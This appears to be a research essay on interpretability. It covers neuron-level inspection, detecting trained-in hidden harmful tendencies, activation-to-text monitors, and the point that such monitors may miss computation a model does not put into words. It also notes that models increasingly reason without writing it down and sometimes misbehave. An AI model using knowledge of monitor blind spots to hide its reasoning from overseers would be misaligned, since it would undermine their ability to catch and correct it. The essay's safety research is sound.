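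It covers only half of the mechanism. The two topics have little in common except the answer. To predict whether the neuron would respond to another subject, an inspector would need to know whether that subject involves a John, and token numbers don't contain that information. The inspector could list the cases it had seen, but the list wouldn't help much in predicting new ones.

A neuron's modes can also be partly understood without human concepts. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. We can learn from the connections between neurons that there are two modes and when each is in use, but we need knowledge of the world to recognize that one is about a state and the other about storms.

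Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to look for behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into the model. An inspector that knew nothing about people could use this comparison to find where the model had changed, but couldn't tell whether the change was a new writing style or a hidden tendency to do harm.

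Shone and Dunlap also used neurons, chosen partly by their descriptions, to detect harmful text. These detectors generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. All of these methods need a person to supply the idea of harm through a description, a keyword or a label.

An inspector without human concepts could probably locate copying, matching and counting, trace which parts of a model depend on which, and notice when they change. To predict what the model will do with new text, it would also need long lists of which tokens belong together, and those lists would gradually come to resemble a map of human knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal depends on keeping such knowledge out of the inspecting system, so a language model is an awkward thing for it to study.

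### Translating activations into text

The laboratories that study these models are moving towards human concepts. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining a model's mechanisms. The team now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

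One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better at this than its earlier models. Anthropic also has to investigate when its models misbehave, and investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, which a list of token numbers would not tell them. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they have had more success translating its activations into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

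This change is evidence about what will be useful soon, but weaker evidence about what structural methods could eventually find, since a team can drop a goal that is slow but possible. A fluent translation, like the labels Heap and colleagues studied, may also fit an activation without capturing what the model does with it. Running the same translator on a model with random weights would be a reasonable check.

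Some of a model's computation may not translate well into human concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents a method for identifying the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and finds that they form a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Matching a token with its earlier copy, or lining up a character count with the width of a line, is probably part of the automatic processing. A monitor that reads only what a model could put into words might miss such steps, even though they are among the easiest to describe from the weights.
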